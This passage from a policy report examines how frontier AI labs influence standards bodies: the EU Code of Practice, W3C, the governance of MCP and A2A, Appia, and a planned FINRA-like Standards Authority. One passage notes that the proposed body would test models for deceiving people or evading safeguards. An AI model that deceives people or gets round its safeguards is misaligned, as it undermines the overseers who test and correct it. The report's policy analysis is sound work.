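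The second draft of the Code used the same logic. It gave the example of an "if-then" requirement: if a model has a certain capability, its provider must put certain safeguards in place. The final version requires each provider of a model with systemic risk to write its own Safety and Security Framework and send it to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it. The provider must then send a separate report on each model, normally by the time of release.

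Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) write in *Safety Frameworks and Standards* that proposals such as the Code build indirectly on both company frameworks and risk management standards. Marta Ziosi was well placed to know, as a vice-chair of the working group on risk assessment. However, the paper does not trace individual clauses to their origins or specify how much came from the labs.

Its main purpose was to compare the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards, chiefly ISO 31000 on risk management and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies ISO 31000 to AI.

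| Step | International standards | The five company frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Assign responsibility | Top management is accountable; a separate body oversees it | A named officer or group decides; some also have an oversight body |
| Identify risks | A process for finding risks, including new ones | Mostly a fixed list, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks |
| Decide how much risk is too much | Criteria linked to likelihood and severity | Capability thresholds, usually described in words |
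| Analyse the risk | Several techniques that complement one another | Mainly tests of the model |
| Reduce the risk | Choose measures, justify them and check what risk remains | Safeguards linked to thresholds, with few details of how the company will apply them |

The frameworks follow the same overall sequence as the general standards. They also include useful measures that the standards lack, such as early signs of danger that trigger deeper testing, and safeguards like releasing a model in stages. Some also provide for outside testing.

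The biggest gap is between a test result and a level of risk. Aviation rules limit catastrophic failures to less than one per billion flight hours. A lab's threshold might describe a model that gives substantial help to someone making a biological weapon. Reaching that threshold shows that the model is more dangerous, but not how likely an attack is or how many people it might kill. The frameworks rarely explain why a threshold was set where it was, and Ziosi and colleagues could not tell whether a given level represents the same amount of risk for different dangers. Frontier AI lacks aviation's decades of accident data, so the labs could hardly have produced comparable figures, but they could have explained their reasoning.

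The frameworks also tend not to define risk explicitly, but OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for which risks they cover. Both require a risk to be "net new" and either instantaneous or irremediable. Biased hiring software probably wouldn't meet these criteria, since employers discriminated long before AI. The final Code's list of named risks also omits discrimination, though the lobbying and the Act's definition explain this at least as well as borrowing from the frameworks does.

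The Code fills some of the gaps in the company frameworks. Most of those frameworks do not make clear whether the people responsible for risk will have enough resources, while the Code requires providers to give them staff, money, information and computing power. It also divides responsibility into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. These measures reflect best practice in other safety-critical industries, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), so the labs were not their only source.

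Frontier labs may still have a large say in what the Code demands. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), appropriate measures will often have to match "at least the state of the art". Only a few companies work on the most advanced models, so their methods do much to set that level. This can make the requirements stricter as well as looser, because regulators may come to expect one lab's better safeguard from the others.

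An officer list would show 13 independent experts and no lab employees, just as it would if the labs had never attended a meeting or written a framework. If CEN and CENELEC write harmonised standards to replace the Code, they will probably start from its text. Ziosi and colleagues also recommend that future standards combine the rigour of ISO's methods with the labs' innovations. Ideas that Anthropic or OpenAI first wrote down as company policy could then become part of a European standard without either company holding a post in JTC 21.

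## Web standards and agent protocols: where labs write the specification

Unlike JTC 21, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes many of the standards behind web browsers, publishes the names and employers of the people in its groups. For *Who shapes Web standards?*, Xavier, Rocha and Cortiz (2025) downloaded those records in July 2024 and counted each organisation's representatives in each group as a rough measure of its priorities.

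The records covered 195 groups, including 43 working groups, the only kind that can produce a W3C standard, and nine interest groups. Both kinds are "chartered", which means only W3C members, staff and invited experts can join. Nearly all the others were community groups, which anyone can join. These often try out ideas before a working group takes them up.

In the chartered groups, 20 of 397 organisations, or 5 per cent, supplied half of all representatives. The open groups were less concentrated, scoring 0.44 on the Gini index compared with 0.68 for the chartered groups. A score of 0 means that every organisation sends the same number of people, and a score near 1 means that one organisation sends almost everybody. Xavier and colleagues suspect that W3C's membership fee discourages smaller organisations.

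Google had 693 people across all the groups, three times as many as Microsoft, which came second. Companies with more than 250 employees supplied 69 per cent of the members' representatives. The 69 per cent is approximate because the researchers used a language model to sort organisations by type, and it was right for 87 per cent of the 60 they checked by hand.

Each organisation has one vote at W3C, so Google has one vote despite having 693 people there. A large team can still make a proposal look widely supported and defend it in more places, much as critics say happens in JTC 21. But Xavier and colleagues caution that editing a specification, chairing a group and writing technical text may also affect the outcome, none of which they counted. They also found that W3C works more like a patchwork of separate projects than a single enterprise. Of the organisations active in the 38 largest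 groups, 91 per cent had more than half of their people in one of five subject areas. A small organisation can therefore have real influence in a field that Google ignores.

The study covers the web in general. It places W3C's two machine learning groups in the same area as graphics and streaming, an area that attracts hardware makers and Chinese technology firms such as Intel, Huawei and Alibaba. OpenAI appears only as the supplier of the model used to sort the organisations.

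Earlier research that Xavier and colleagues cite found that most W3C standards begin elsewhere and reach the consortium once companies need their products to work together. Protocols for AI agents, programs that use other software to carry out tasks, also began inside companies. Those companies took them to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, where the frontier labs do hold leadership posts.

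### The Model Context Protocol

A language model on its own can only produce output such as text. To look up an order or book a meeting, it needs a connection to other software. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, specifies a common way to make that connection.

The owner of a calendar service, for example, runs a program called an MCP server, which lists the actions it offers, such as finding a free slot, and the information each action needs. An AI application reads the list, lets the model choose an action, sends the request in the agreed format and passes the result back to the model. Any other application that follows MCP can use the same server. According to SD Times, developers had created more than 10,000 servers by December 2025, and Microsoft Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT had adopted the protocol.

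David Soria Parra of Anthropic wrote the rules for changing the Model Context Protocol. His *Model Context Protocol Governance* (2025) proposed a hierarchy of contributors, maintainers, core maintainers and lead maintainers. Anyone can propose a change, but a maintainer must sponsor it (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The core maintainers meet every two weeks to discuss and vote on proposals.

The Model Context Protocol governance page listed two lead maintainers and six other core maintainers in December 2026. The lead maintainers can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove the core maintainers. The page uses the traditional open-source title "Benevolent Dictator for Life" for their role.

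| Person | Role | Employer, with date |
|---|---|---|
| David Soria Parra | Lead maintainer | Anthropic, April 2026 |
| Den Delimarsky | Lead maintainer | Anthropic, April 2026 |
| Peter Alexander | Core maintainer | Anthropic, January 2026 |
| Paul Carleton | Core maintainer | Anthropic, February 2026 |
| Nick Cooper | Core maintainer | OpenAI, April 2026 |
| Caitie McCaffrey | Core maintainer | Microsoft, April 2026 |
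| Kurtis Van Gent | Core maintainer | Google, January 2026 |
| Clare Liguori | Core maintainer | Amazon Web Services, April 2026 |

The information about employers comes from Model Context Protocol's *January MCP Core Maintainer Update* (2026) and an April announcement (2026), and from two publications by the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the project: *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (2026) and *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026).

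Stand-alone labs therefore hold five of the eight posts. The broad count is seven, or all eight if it includes Amazon. None of the SC 42 and JTC 21 officers whose employers are known worked for a stand-alone lab.

Soria Parra's proposal gave the posts to individuals instead of companies, partly to "prevent capture by any single organization". No company can demand a post, and a maintainer who changes jobs keeps theirs. But the rule does not limit how many maintainers can work for one company, and half of them now work for Anthropic. A company can also gain a post by hiring the person who holds it.

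Anthropic's staff cannot amend the rules alone. Only the lead maintainers can propose an amendment, which then needs approval from two-thirds of the core maintainers and from LF Projects, the Linux Foundation entity that houses MCP. Anthropic is two votes short of two-thirds, whether or not the two leads count among the voters. But the leads could first change who the core maintainers are, which weakens the protection for other companies. They can appoint people directly, without a nomination from the group, according to the project's description of the roles (Model Context Protocol).

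Anthropic donated MCP to the Linux Foundation in December 2025 and described the donation as a commitment to keeping it a "neutral, open standard". Four months later, Soria Parra told a panel that "little has actually changed" for the project and its governance.

Competitors have nevertheless made large changes to the protocol. In January 2026 MCP gained its first official extension, which lets a tool display a form or a dashboard inside a chat. Nalley writes that OpenAI and Anthropic developed it together, building on OpenAI's software kit and a community project.

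The July 2026 version, described in Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), made the core of the protocol "stateless", meaning that a server no longer has to remember earlier messages in a session. This makes it easier to spread requests over many machines. Van Gent, who works for Google's cloud division, drove the working group that led the stateless proposal. Cloud companies have an obvious interest in that change, and Anthropic's veto did not stop it.

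### Agent2Agent

MCP connects an agent to tools, while Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to one another. An agent's owner publishes an "agent card", a structured description of what the agent can do and how to reach it. Another agent reads the card, sends a task and receives the result. A retailer's purchasing agent could find a supplier's agent this way and ask for a quote, even if different companies built them.

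Google launched A2A in April 2025, and IBM merged its own competing protocol into it that August. The first stable version followed in March 2026 and added signed cards, which let an agent check who issued a card, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). By August 2026, A2A had more than 150 supporting organisations, and Huawei was using it to connect its phones' built-in assistant to other companies' apps.

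Google gave up formal control of the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol early, transferring it to a new Linux Foundation project in June 2025 (Surapaneni, Segal and Vakoc, 2025, *Google Cloud donates A2A to Linux Foundation*). A March 2026 copy of the project's governance file gives control to a technical steering committee with eight seats, one each for Google, Microsoft, Cisco, Amazon Web Services, Salesforce, ServiceNow, SAP and IBM. Todd Segal, who co-signed Google's announcement, holds Google's seat.

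Each member has one vote and none has a veto. A meeting needs at least four members to make decisions, which pass by a majority of those present. Three companies could therefore carry a vote at a poorly attended meeting. An electronic vote needs five.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a seat on this committee, so the narrow count of frontier labs is zero. The broad count is two, for Google and Microsoft, or three with Amazon. Those three and IBM give Big Tech at least four seats, and the other four companies are also large, so it would be reasonable to say that large technology firms run A2A.

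The company seats are part of what the rules call a "startup phase". The committee must choose a permanent system, such as elections or seats for the heads of subprojects, to take effect 18 months after the project began, unless it sets another date. Counted from June 2025, that is late December 2026. The choice will show how willing the founding companies are to share control with the many organisations that have since adopted the protocol.

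### The Agentic AI Foundation

The Agentic AI Foundation now hosts both A2A and MCP. The Linux Foundation set it up on 9 December 2025 with three founding projects: MCP; goose, an agent from the payments company Block; and AGENTS.md, OpenAI's format for giving instructions to coding agents (Agentic AI Foundation launch announcement, 2025). A2A moved there in August 2026, when the foundation had more than 250 members (Axios, *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home*, 2026). The foundation now lists ten projects.

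A member's rights depend largely on its fee. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* lists four membership levels. Companies that already belong to the Linux Foundation pay these prices, and others pay up to $20,000 more.

| Level | Fee | Place in the governance |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum (eight places, all taken) | $350,000 | A guaranteed board seat each |
| Gold | $200,000 | Can nominate candidates for a shared board seat |
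| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, by number of employees | Can join working groups and nominate people for committees |
| Associate (non-profits, universities and governments) | Free | No vote and no board seat |

The Agentic AI Foundation's eight platinum members are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to DBTA's *The Linux Foundation Announces the Formation of the Agentic AI Foundation*. Zhong Wu of Shopify took the gold members' seat in January 2026, and David Nalley of Amazon Web Services became chair of the board the following month. The board appointed a technical committee with one person from each platinum member. The committee reviews proposals for new projects, and anyone can watch its meetings.

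The stand-alone labs hold two of these nine board seats. The broad count is four, or five with Amazon, which would be a majority. On the eight-seat technical committee, the corresponding figures are also two, four and five. No single company has enough votes to control either body.

Civil society groups can take part in the foundation but can't vote, as is the case for the EU-funded groups in JTC 21. The foundation's associate members include Consumer Reports, several universities and the US Army, IT Brief UK reported.

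The day after the launch, Melvin Carvalho criticized the fees on a W3C mailing list, writing that they looked like a "pay for access model". Cornejo (2025), in *Re: Agentic AI Foundation*, pointed out that W3C and Eclipse, another open-source foundation, also charge fees, and said that the money mostly pays administrative staff. That is a fair answer to the complaint about charging, but it does not address the board seats. W3C gives each member one vote, even a member with 693 representatives.

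The $350,000 buys a seat on a board that handles strategy, the budget and new projects. MCP's maintainers and A2A's steering committee, not the board, write the protocols. Anthropic's power over the wording of MCP comes from its two lead maintainers and would be much the same without a board seat.

A2A and MCP share a host but are governed differently, although the foundation wrote when A2A joined that its projects are "governed in the same way and in the same place". Under A2A's March rules, Google has one of eight votes over the protocol it started. Two Anthropic employees can veto any change to MCP.

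### The IETF group on AI crawlers

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) offers a useful contrast because its AI Preferences group, set up in January 2025, is working on something the labs care about a great deal, the use of web content in AI. The group is writing two documents, one defining a vocabulary for stating which uses of a work its owner allows and the other a method for attaching that statement to web content. The result will resemble robots.txt, the file site owners use to ask crawlers to keep out. Crawlers will be able to ignore the stated preferences because the group is not building any means of enforcement.

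IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* names the group's officers, and IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref) Internet Drafts* names both documents' authors. Neither page gives employers, but the vocabulary draft does (Keller and Thomson, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, 2026).

| Post | Holder | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Mark Nottingham | Not checked |
| Chair | Suresh Krishnan | Not checked |
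| Area director, who oversees the group | Mike Bishop | Not checked |
| Author, vocabulary | Paul Keller | Open Future |
| Author and editor, vocabulary; author, web method | Martin Thomson | Mozilla |
| Author, web method | Gary Illyes | Not checked |

Open Future is a non-profit that works on digital rights and the commons, and Mozilla makes the Firefox browser. Neither is a frontier lab or a Big Tech firm, so both counts are zero for the two people with a known employer. The other four of the six remain unchecked, so this is weak evidence about the group as a whole. It shows, however, that people from outside the AI industry can draft standards on a subject that directly affects the labs.

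The editors had some power over the content of the draft. Participants disagreed about whether the vocabulary should cover only the use of a work in training or also its use when a finished model answers a question. Open Future (2026) recounts that the two positions "proved to be irreconcilable" and that the editors decided to keep a broad category for such uses in the draft. Keller's employer wrote this account and was candid about the editors' role.

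But the decision was not final. In September 2025 the chairs asked the group whether the documents were ready, and the response was "not one we anticipated", according to IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025). The group could not reach consensus, and notes from a later IETF meeting show that the chairs moved to a minimal version with fewer contentious terms. Keller and Thomson were on their eighth numbered revision in September 2026, a year after the original deadline.

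An MCP lead maintainer could have settled the same argument in an afternoon. MCP has published five versions in less than two years, and developers like it partly for that speed. The IETF's procedure gives a publisher or a rights group a much better chance of stopping a text it cannot accept, but the procedure has also left websites without an agreed way to state their preferences.

### Is writing the protocol capture?

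The argument that lab-written specifications are a form of capture starts with lock-in, as with Nvidia's CUDA. By July 2026 developers were downloading MCP's software development kits more than 400 million times a month, so its first authors' choices will be hard to undo.

Some of those choices affect security. Nalley cites Paul Carleton, one of MCP's maintainers at Anthropic, who explains that in older systems a developer registers an application with a service in advance, which gives the service a reason to trust it. MCP lets applications and servers connect without any prior relationship, and an attacker can use this to trick people into granting access they did not mean to give. The maintainers are working on remedies, but in the meantime every company that adopts MCP takes on the problem.

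The best reply is that MCP's open-source licence lets anyone, including competitors, implement, copy or alter the protocol without paying Anthropic or asking permission. If Anthropic used its veto to favour Claude, then OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon could publish their own version, and their products have enough users to attract developers to it. This threat probably restrains Anthropic more than the voting rules do. It also helps explain why rivals were willing to adopt a protocol they did not control.

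A small software company has the same legal right but could not make the same threat, because few would follow it. The public is in an even weaker position. Rivals on a board check one another where their interests conflict, but have no reason to where they agree. If someone proposed that an agent must always ask its user before spending money, every large company involved might prefer a looser rule, and Consumer Reports would have no vote to cast against them.

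*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025) distinguishes technical interoperability, which means connecting systems, from regulatory interoperability, which means making rules consistent with one another. Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, funded the report, but the distinction is sound. MCP and A2A are technical in this sense. They do not specify which dangers a lab must test for, and they carry no presumption of conformity, so a lab that edits MCP is not writing its own legal duties. The report also lists Marta Janczarski, the SC 42 convenor, as a national standards officer at Microsoft, so Corporate Europe Observatory is no longer the only source for her employer.

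The work of connecting systems overlaps with the work of making them safe. Clare Liguori, the maintainer from Amazon, told the April panel that MCP is valuable to customers because it gives them a "control point" where they can restrict what agents do. Nick Cooper of OpenAI said security and authentication had been among the fastest-changing parts of the specification. If a regulator later requires companies to control their agents, the controls MCP already supports will look like the practical ones, and the maintainers will have chosen them. Caitie McCaffrey of Microsoft added, correctly, that no single protocol will solve every security problem, which leaves room for other safeguards.

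On current evidence, Anthropic has great influence over MCP, but this does not amount to capture in the sense used here, because no public rule has changed in its favour and competitors have won substantial changes. The case for capture would be much stronger if the lead maintainers vetoed a safeguard that users had asked for, or if a law came to rely on MCP while one company's employees could still veto every change to it.

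## Appia and the planned Standards Authority: standards bodies founded by the labs

The stand-alone labs hold no known leadership posts in SC 42 or JTC 21, but they have been founding their own bodies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft set up the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. In June 2026 OpenAI helped found the Appia Foundation, which writes criteria for checking whether AI systems meet existing rules. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would set rules for testing the most capable models. Founders have powers that a convenor or editor in a formal body lacks. For example, they can decide who may join, who pays and how the rules can change.

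### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum's four founders kept the main decisions for themselves, as is normal for a trade association. In *Our purpose*, they said they would arrange the Forum's charter, governance and funding, with a working group and an executive board to lead the work. An advisory board of people from varied backgrounds would help with strategy, and the companies planned to consult governments and civil society.

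The founders wanted the Forum to work on safety, including standards and evaluations. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that the three labs now also use it to share information about Chinese competitors that try to copy their models by collecting the models' answers. The labs are entitled to protect their products, but this work serves their business interests at least as much as the public's. A safety body can easily take on such work if its members alone decide what it does.

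### Appia

The Linux Foundation (2026) announced Appia on 17 June and hosts it through its Joint Development Foundation, which provides legal and administrative support to groups that write specifications. Its 13 initial members are three model developers (OpenAI, Google and Microsoft), the chip designer Arm, six companies that use AI in industry, networks or payments (Siemens, Schneider Electric, Omron, Mitsubishi Electric, Mastercard and Ericsson), and three that assess or insure AI systems (Nemko, Naaia and Armilla AI). Anthropic, Amazon and Meta are not among them. Craig Shank is Appia's executive director.

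Appia's specifications are meant to turn general standards, such as those from SC 42, into criteria that an assessor can check. They have two layers, one covering what a rule requires and the other how to test for it. Each company shows only that the part it controls meets the criteria, and companies further down the supply chain can reuse that evidence.

For example, suppose a software company builds a tool for screening job applicants on an OpenAI model. OpenAI would show once that the model meets the relevant criteria. The software company would rely on that evidence and show that it had configured and monitored its own tool properly. This could supply evidence about the model itself, which an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not provide. The criteria for models would also be very important, because a weak test of one model could affect every product built on it.

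OpenAI, Google and Microsoft therefore help write the criteria for evidence they will supply. Other members have reasons to want strict criteria. Siemens and Mastercard need to trust the AI they use, and Armilla AI works in insurance, where unreliable evidence leads to badly priced policies. Nemko, which tests and certifies products, gains from more assessments but also needs people to trust its certificates. OpenAI is only one of 13 members, and a broad definition of "frontier lab" adds only Google and Microsoft.

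The people affected by AI systems' decisions have no comparable place in Appia. Shank said at the launch that these systems now make decisions about people's loans, jobs and children's schools. But according to the Appia Foundation's FAQ, members write the specifications, in working groups open to all members. Academia, government and civil society are to take part through an advisory board, which Appia had not yet formed at the time. The membership tiers are steering, general and contributor. In the FAQ, Appia invites newcomers to join the general and contributor tiers, so the steering places may be available only on other terms.

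Appia claims no regulatory authority, and meeting its criteria does not prove that a company complies with the law. Companies could still face pressure to meet the criteria if customers put them in contracts or insurers ask for them. Appia says some specifications may eventually become standards if other bodies adopt them. One possible route is ISO's accelerated procedure, which Roberts and Ziosi considered vulnerable to corporate capture.

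OpenAI says it backs Appia because outside assessors need a common method. It argues that shared criteria would let national institutions trust one another's assessments, so developers would not have to repeat much the same tests in each country. The first specifications will show how demanding the criteria are. A roadmap from Nemko Digital (2026) scheduled the specifications for August, but it is unclear whether Appia met that date.

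### From the G7 to the Standards Authority

The planned authority began as a proposal for a body with government oversight. On 17 June 2026, the day of Appia's launch, the heads of several AI companies joined G7 leaders for a working lunch in Evian, France. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) describes the discussion. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would cooperate closely with other democracies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic urged governments not to split into separate systems. Sam Altman of OpenAI told them, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine."

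Two weeks later Altman proposed a US-led international forum of government representatives and independent experts, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Hassabis proposed a more detailed plan on 14 July in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It called for a federally overseen body modelled on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates US brokerages. Industry would provide most of the body's funding.

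Under Hassabis's plan, the body would choose benchmarks to decide which models count as "frontier". Developers would voluntarily submit those models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs that a model deceives people or evades its safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before being released in the United States. The rules would apply to foreign and open frontier models too, but models that aren't frontier would be exempt.

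The idea quickly gained support from people who often disagree about regulation. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) lists among its supporters Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who has generally opposed technology regulation. It also cites a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that the White House was considering such a body and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the proposal. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA, would have overseen the new body.

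Anthropic, OpenAI and Google began discussing a standards body among themselves before Amodei publicly called on 12 September for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to unnamed sources in The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two labs on an idea that came from Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

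The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported the most important change on 24 September. The labs now planned to go ahead "without government oversight", according to unnamed people familiar with the matter, and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. According to a summary of the report by Stan (2026), *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the labs had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The summary adds that members of the working group had considered several well-known people for chief executive.

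OpenAI's statement confirms that the three companies are working on a standards body modeled on FINRA. The details about its name, timetable, search for a chief executive and lack of government oversight all come from unnamed sources. No launch appears to have been announced by early December 2026, so early 2027 is the more likely launch date.

| | Frontier Model Forum | Appia Foundation | Planned Standards Authority |
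|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI | 13 initial members, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI |
| Later members | Not checked | Organisations can join and help write the specifications | Not announced |
| Funding | Arranged by the founders | Three membership tiers; fees not checked | Not announced; Hassabis proposed mostly industry money |
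| Choice of leaders | Founders set up the executive board | An executive director and a steering committee; method of appointment not checked | Working group has considered candidates for chief executive (unnamed sources) |
| What it writes | Best practice on frontier safety | Criteria for assessing AI systems, based on existing standards | Standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors (press reports) |
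| Enforcement | None known | None of its own | No powers announced |

### How FINRA works, and where the comparison fails

FINRA is a private organisation funded by the brokerages it regulates. It writes rules, examines firms and can fine or expel them. It has this power because US securities law requires most brokerages that deal with the public to belong to it. The SEC must approve most changes to FINRA's rules, and firms can appeal its penalties to the SEC. More of FINRA's governors represent the public than the industry, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations.

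The planned authority would reportedly lack compulsory membership and a public supervisor, the two features that matter most. A brokerage that dislikes a FINRA rule cannot resign and keep trading with the public, but OpenAI could leave the authority over a rule it disliked and release its model the same day, unless it had signed a contract that prevented this. No agency would have to review the authority's rules, including any that suited its founders.

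The stalled federal plan might not have matched FINRA either. An executive order can direct federal agencies, but compulsory membership for every frontier lab would probably have needed an act of Congress. Kahn notes that the SEC is the only federal agency with a clear legal mandate to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and supervise them. That may explain why the White House considered giving the job to a securities regulator instead of an agency with expertise in AI.

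Another difference is that FINRA regulates thousands of brokerages, so it can expel one without endangering its own future. An authority with three main funders could lose a large part of its budget, and much of its reason to exist, if one of them left. Its staff would know this when they had to tell a founding lab that its new model had failed a test.

The work would also be harder. An examiner at a brokerage can compare the firm's records with established rules, but Nguyen and colleagues point out that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". Companies keep changing their models, so a test result may soon be out of date. Unlike FINRA's examinations, tests of a frontier model might produce national security secrets, such as a new way to attack a power grid. A body with early access to every leading model would be an obvious target for spies.

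Kahn reports two criticisms that FINRA itself is too lenient. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement there, has said that its fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply fully. When FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", it labeled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities litigation firms, found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. SLCG's clients may gain from tougher findings against brokers, but a count of zero is still surprising. If a regulator with legal powers and a federal supervisor can be this lenient, one without either will need other protections.

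### The labs' argument from speed and expertise

A private body could move much faster than SC 42. Hassabis suggested updating the tests about every three months at first and dropping those that had become too easy for models. He argued that industry money would help the body hire excellent researchers and buy enough computing power for large-scale testing. Nguyen and colleagues accept that much of the expertise is already in the companies.

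The US government has struggled to build the same capacity. The head of CAISI, its centre for testing AI, resigned in July 2026 after about three months. The administration had replaced its first choice for the post because he had worked for Anthropic. A body outside government might be more stable and could hire people who have worked at AI labs.

The labs also have a reason to want predictable rules. In July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that fears of cyberattacks had forced the administration to improvise restrictions that summer, first on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then on OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The labs could plan more easily for a fixed test and a 30-day review. The same rules could help the public, since officials who improvise can be too lenient as well as too strict.

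But Hassabis made this argument for a federally overseen body that would depend on the labs only at first. The labs would help develop the first tests. Later, the body would write its own and keep them secret so that companies could not train their models to pass. The reported plan keeps the industry's speed and money but lacks the federal oversight Hassabis proposed.

OpenAI has not presented the authority as a substitute for law. On 9 September, less than a week before it confirmed the talks, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). He also promised to keep supporting state legislation in the meantime. Supporting both the authority and legislation is consistent if the authority is an interim measure. But a private body that seemed to work could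 make Congress feel less urgency to legislate, even if none of the founders intended this.

### Opponents and conditional supporters

Meta reportedly opposes the plan, and Mark Zuckerberg advised President Trump against it, according to CNN's *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026). This account is second-hand, and Zuckerberg's reasons are not public. If Meta stays out, the authority will have no power over one of the largest US developers. When Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, the EU could still apply the AI Act to it, but a private authority would have no law to apply.

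In a blog post on 13 September, Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but questioned who would write them and whose interests they would protect, The Straits Times reported. Cohere competes with the labs, so Gomez has an interest too.

The exemption in Hassabis's plan partly answers the charge. Start-ups and universities would not have to submit models below the frontier threshold, so most of the direct burden would fall on the largest developers. But a newcomer that reaches the threshold may find that the incumbents have built the rules around their own methods. Hassabis suggested, for example, that models should produce readable text that shows how they reason. That would help safety researchers, but it could shut out a rival whose model reasons in some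 other way.

Hassabis also wrote that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the frontier labs if the danger became serious enough. This may be its most valuable function, because a lab that pauses alone risks losing customers to the others. It also most resembles a cartel, since competitors would be agreeing to hold back their products. A public supervisor could check whether a slowdown was really about safety, so that customers, rivals and competition authorities wouldn't have to trust the labs' motives.

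Yoshua Bengio, who helped lead the drafting of the EU Code, was more moderate about the original proposal. According to Kahn, he understood the practical case for starting with voluntary tests but wanted a "clear and precise roadmap" to mandatory ones, along with independent audits. Hassabis's plan made the tests compulsory once they were "effective and robust". It did not specify who would decide when they met that standard, and a company that wanted the tests to stay voluntary could always find another flaw in them.

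Brookings argued that governments should accept the offer the companies had made at the G7, but that governments and civil society should help write the standards and the standards should be enforceable. It also wanted the standards to cover how companies use their market power, including whether application developers can connect to their models and get enough computing power. The labs had not offered this. Brookings disclosed that Google and Meta are among its donors, though its recommendations would impose more on both companies than the offer did.

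Its two precedents come from finance. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989, writes standards against money laundering, and countries that ignore them risk being blacklisted, which makes international finance harder for them. National regulators enforce the Basel III rules on how much capital banks must hold. Both examples show that standards can have force without being treaties. But public authorities, not banks, wrote and enforced both sets of rules, so the precedents support the changes Brookings wanted better than they support the offer itself.

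Brookings published its advice on 1 July, when the labs were still asking for cooperation with governments. As far as is known, the plan reported in September meets neither of Brookings's conditions. Governments could still refuse to recognise the authority's certificates until the authority meets them, or develop an alternative. Britain's AI Security Institute said in October that it would work with developers on best practice that could later inform formal standards (AISI, 2026, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*). It does not intend to impose requirements, so this would be a public forum for agreeing on good practice and not yet a regulator.

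### Would the safeguards bind the labs?

The original proposal's main protection against self-dealing was the board. Hassabis's essay said it would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that he envisioned an independent majority. It is not known whether the three labs have kept that idea.

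An independent majority would stop the labs from voting through an easy test, but it might not be able to stop a lab from releasing a model that failed. Suppose the authority finds that a new Google model gives dangerous help with biological weapons, and the outside directors vote that Google should not release it. Google replies that the test is flawed and that a competitor is about to release something similar. The directors can publish their finding, withdraw a certificate or expel Google, but they cannot stop the release unless Google has already given them that power by contract.

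Publicity might be enough in an obvious case, because customers and politicians would react. It would be less effective when the evidence was uncertain, as it often will be. The directors might also hesitate to expel a company that paid a third of the budget.

Nguyen and colleagues report concerns at FINRA about "composition drift", in which public representatives develop conflicts of interest and the board moves away from the public's priorities. An academic on an AI standards body's board might depend on a lab for research funding, own shares in it or hope to work there later. If the labs also choose the first directors, and those directors choose their successors, a formal majority of outsiders may not be very independent.

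Nguyen and colleagues therefore want to divide the work among different funders and institutions, as well as change the board. Only non-industry funders would pay for defining what counts as safe. The labs would fund shared testing tools, possibly through MLCommons, and outside institutions such as RAND and the Center for Democracy and Technology would carry out the evaluations. The commentary compares lab-funded evaluators to the credit-rating agencies that, before the 2008 financial crisis, took fees from the companies whose securities they rated.

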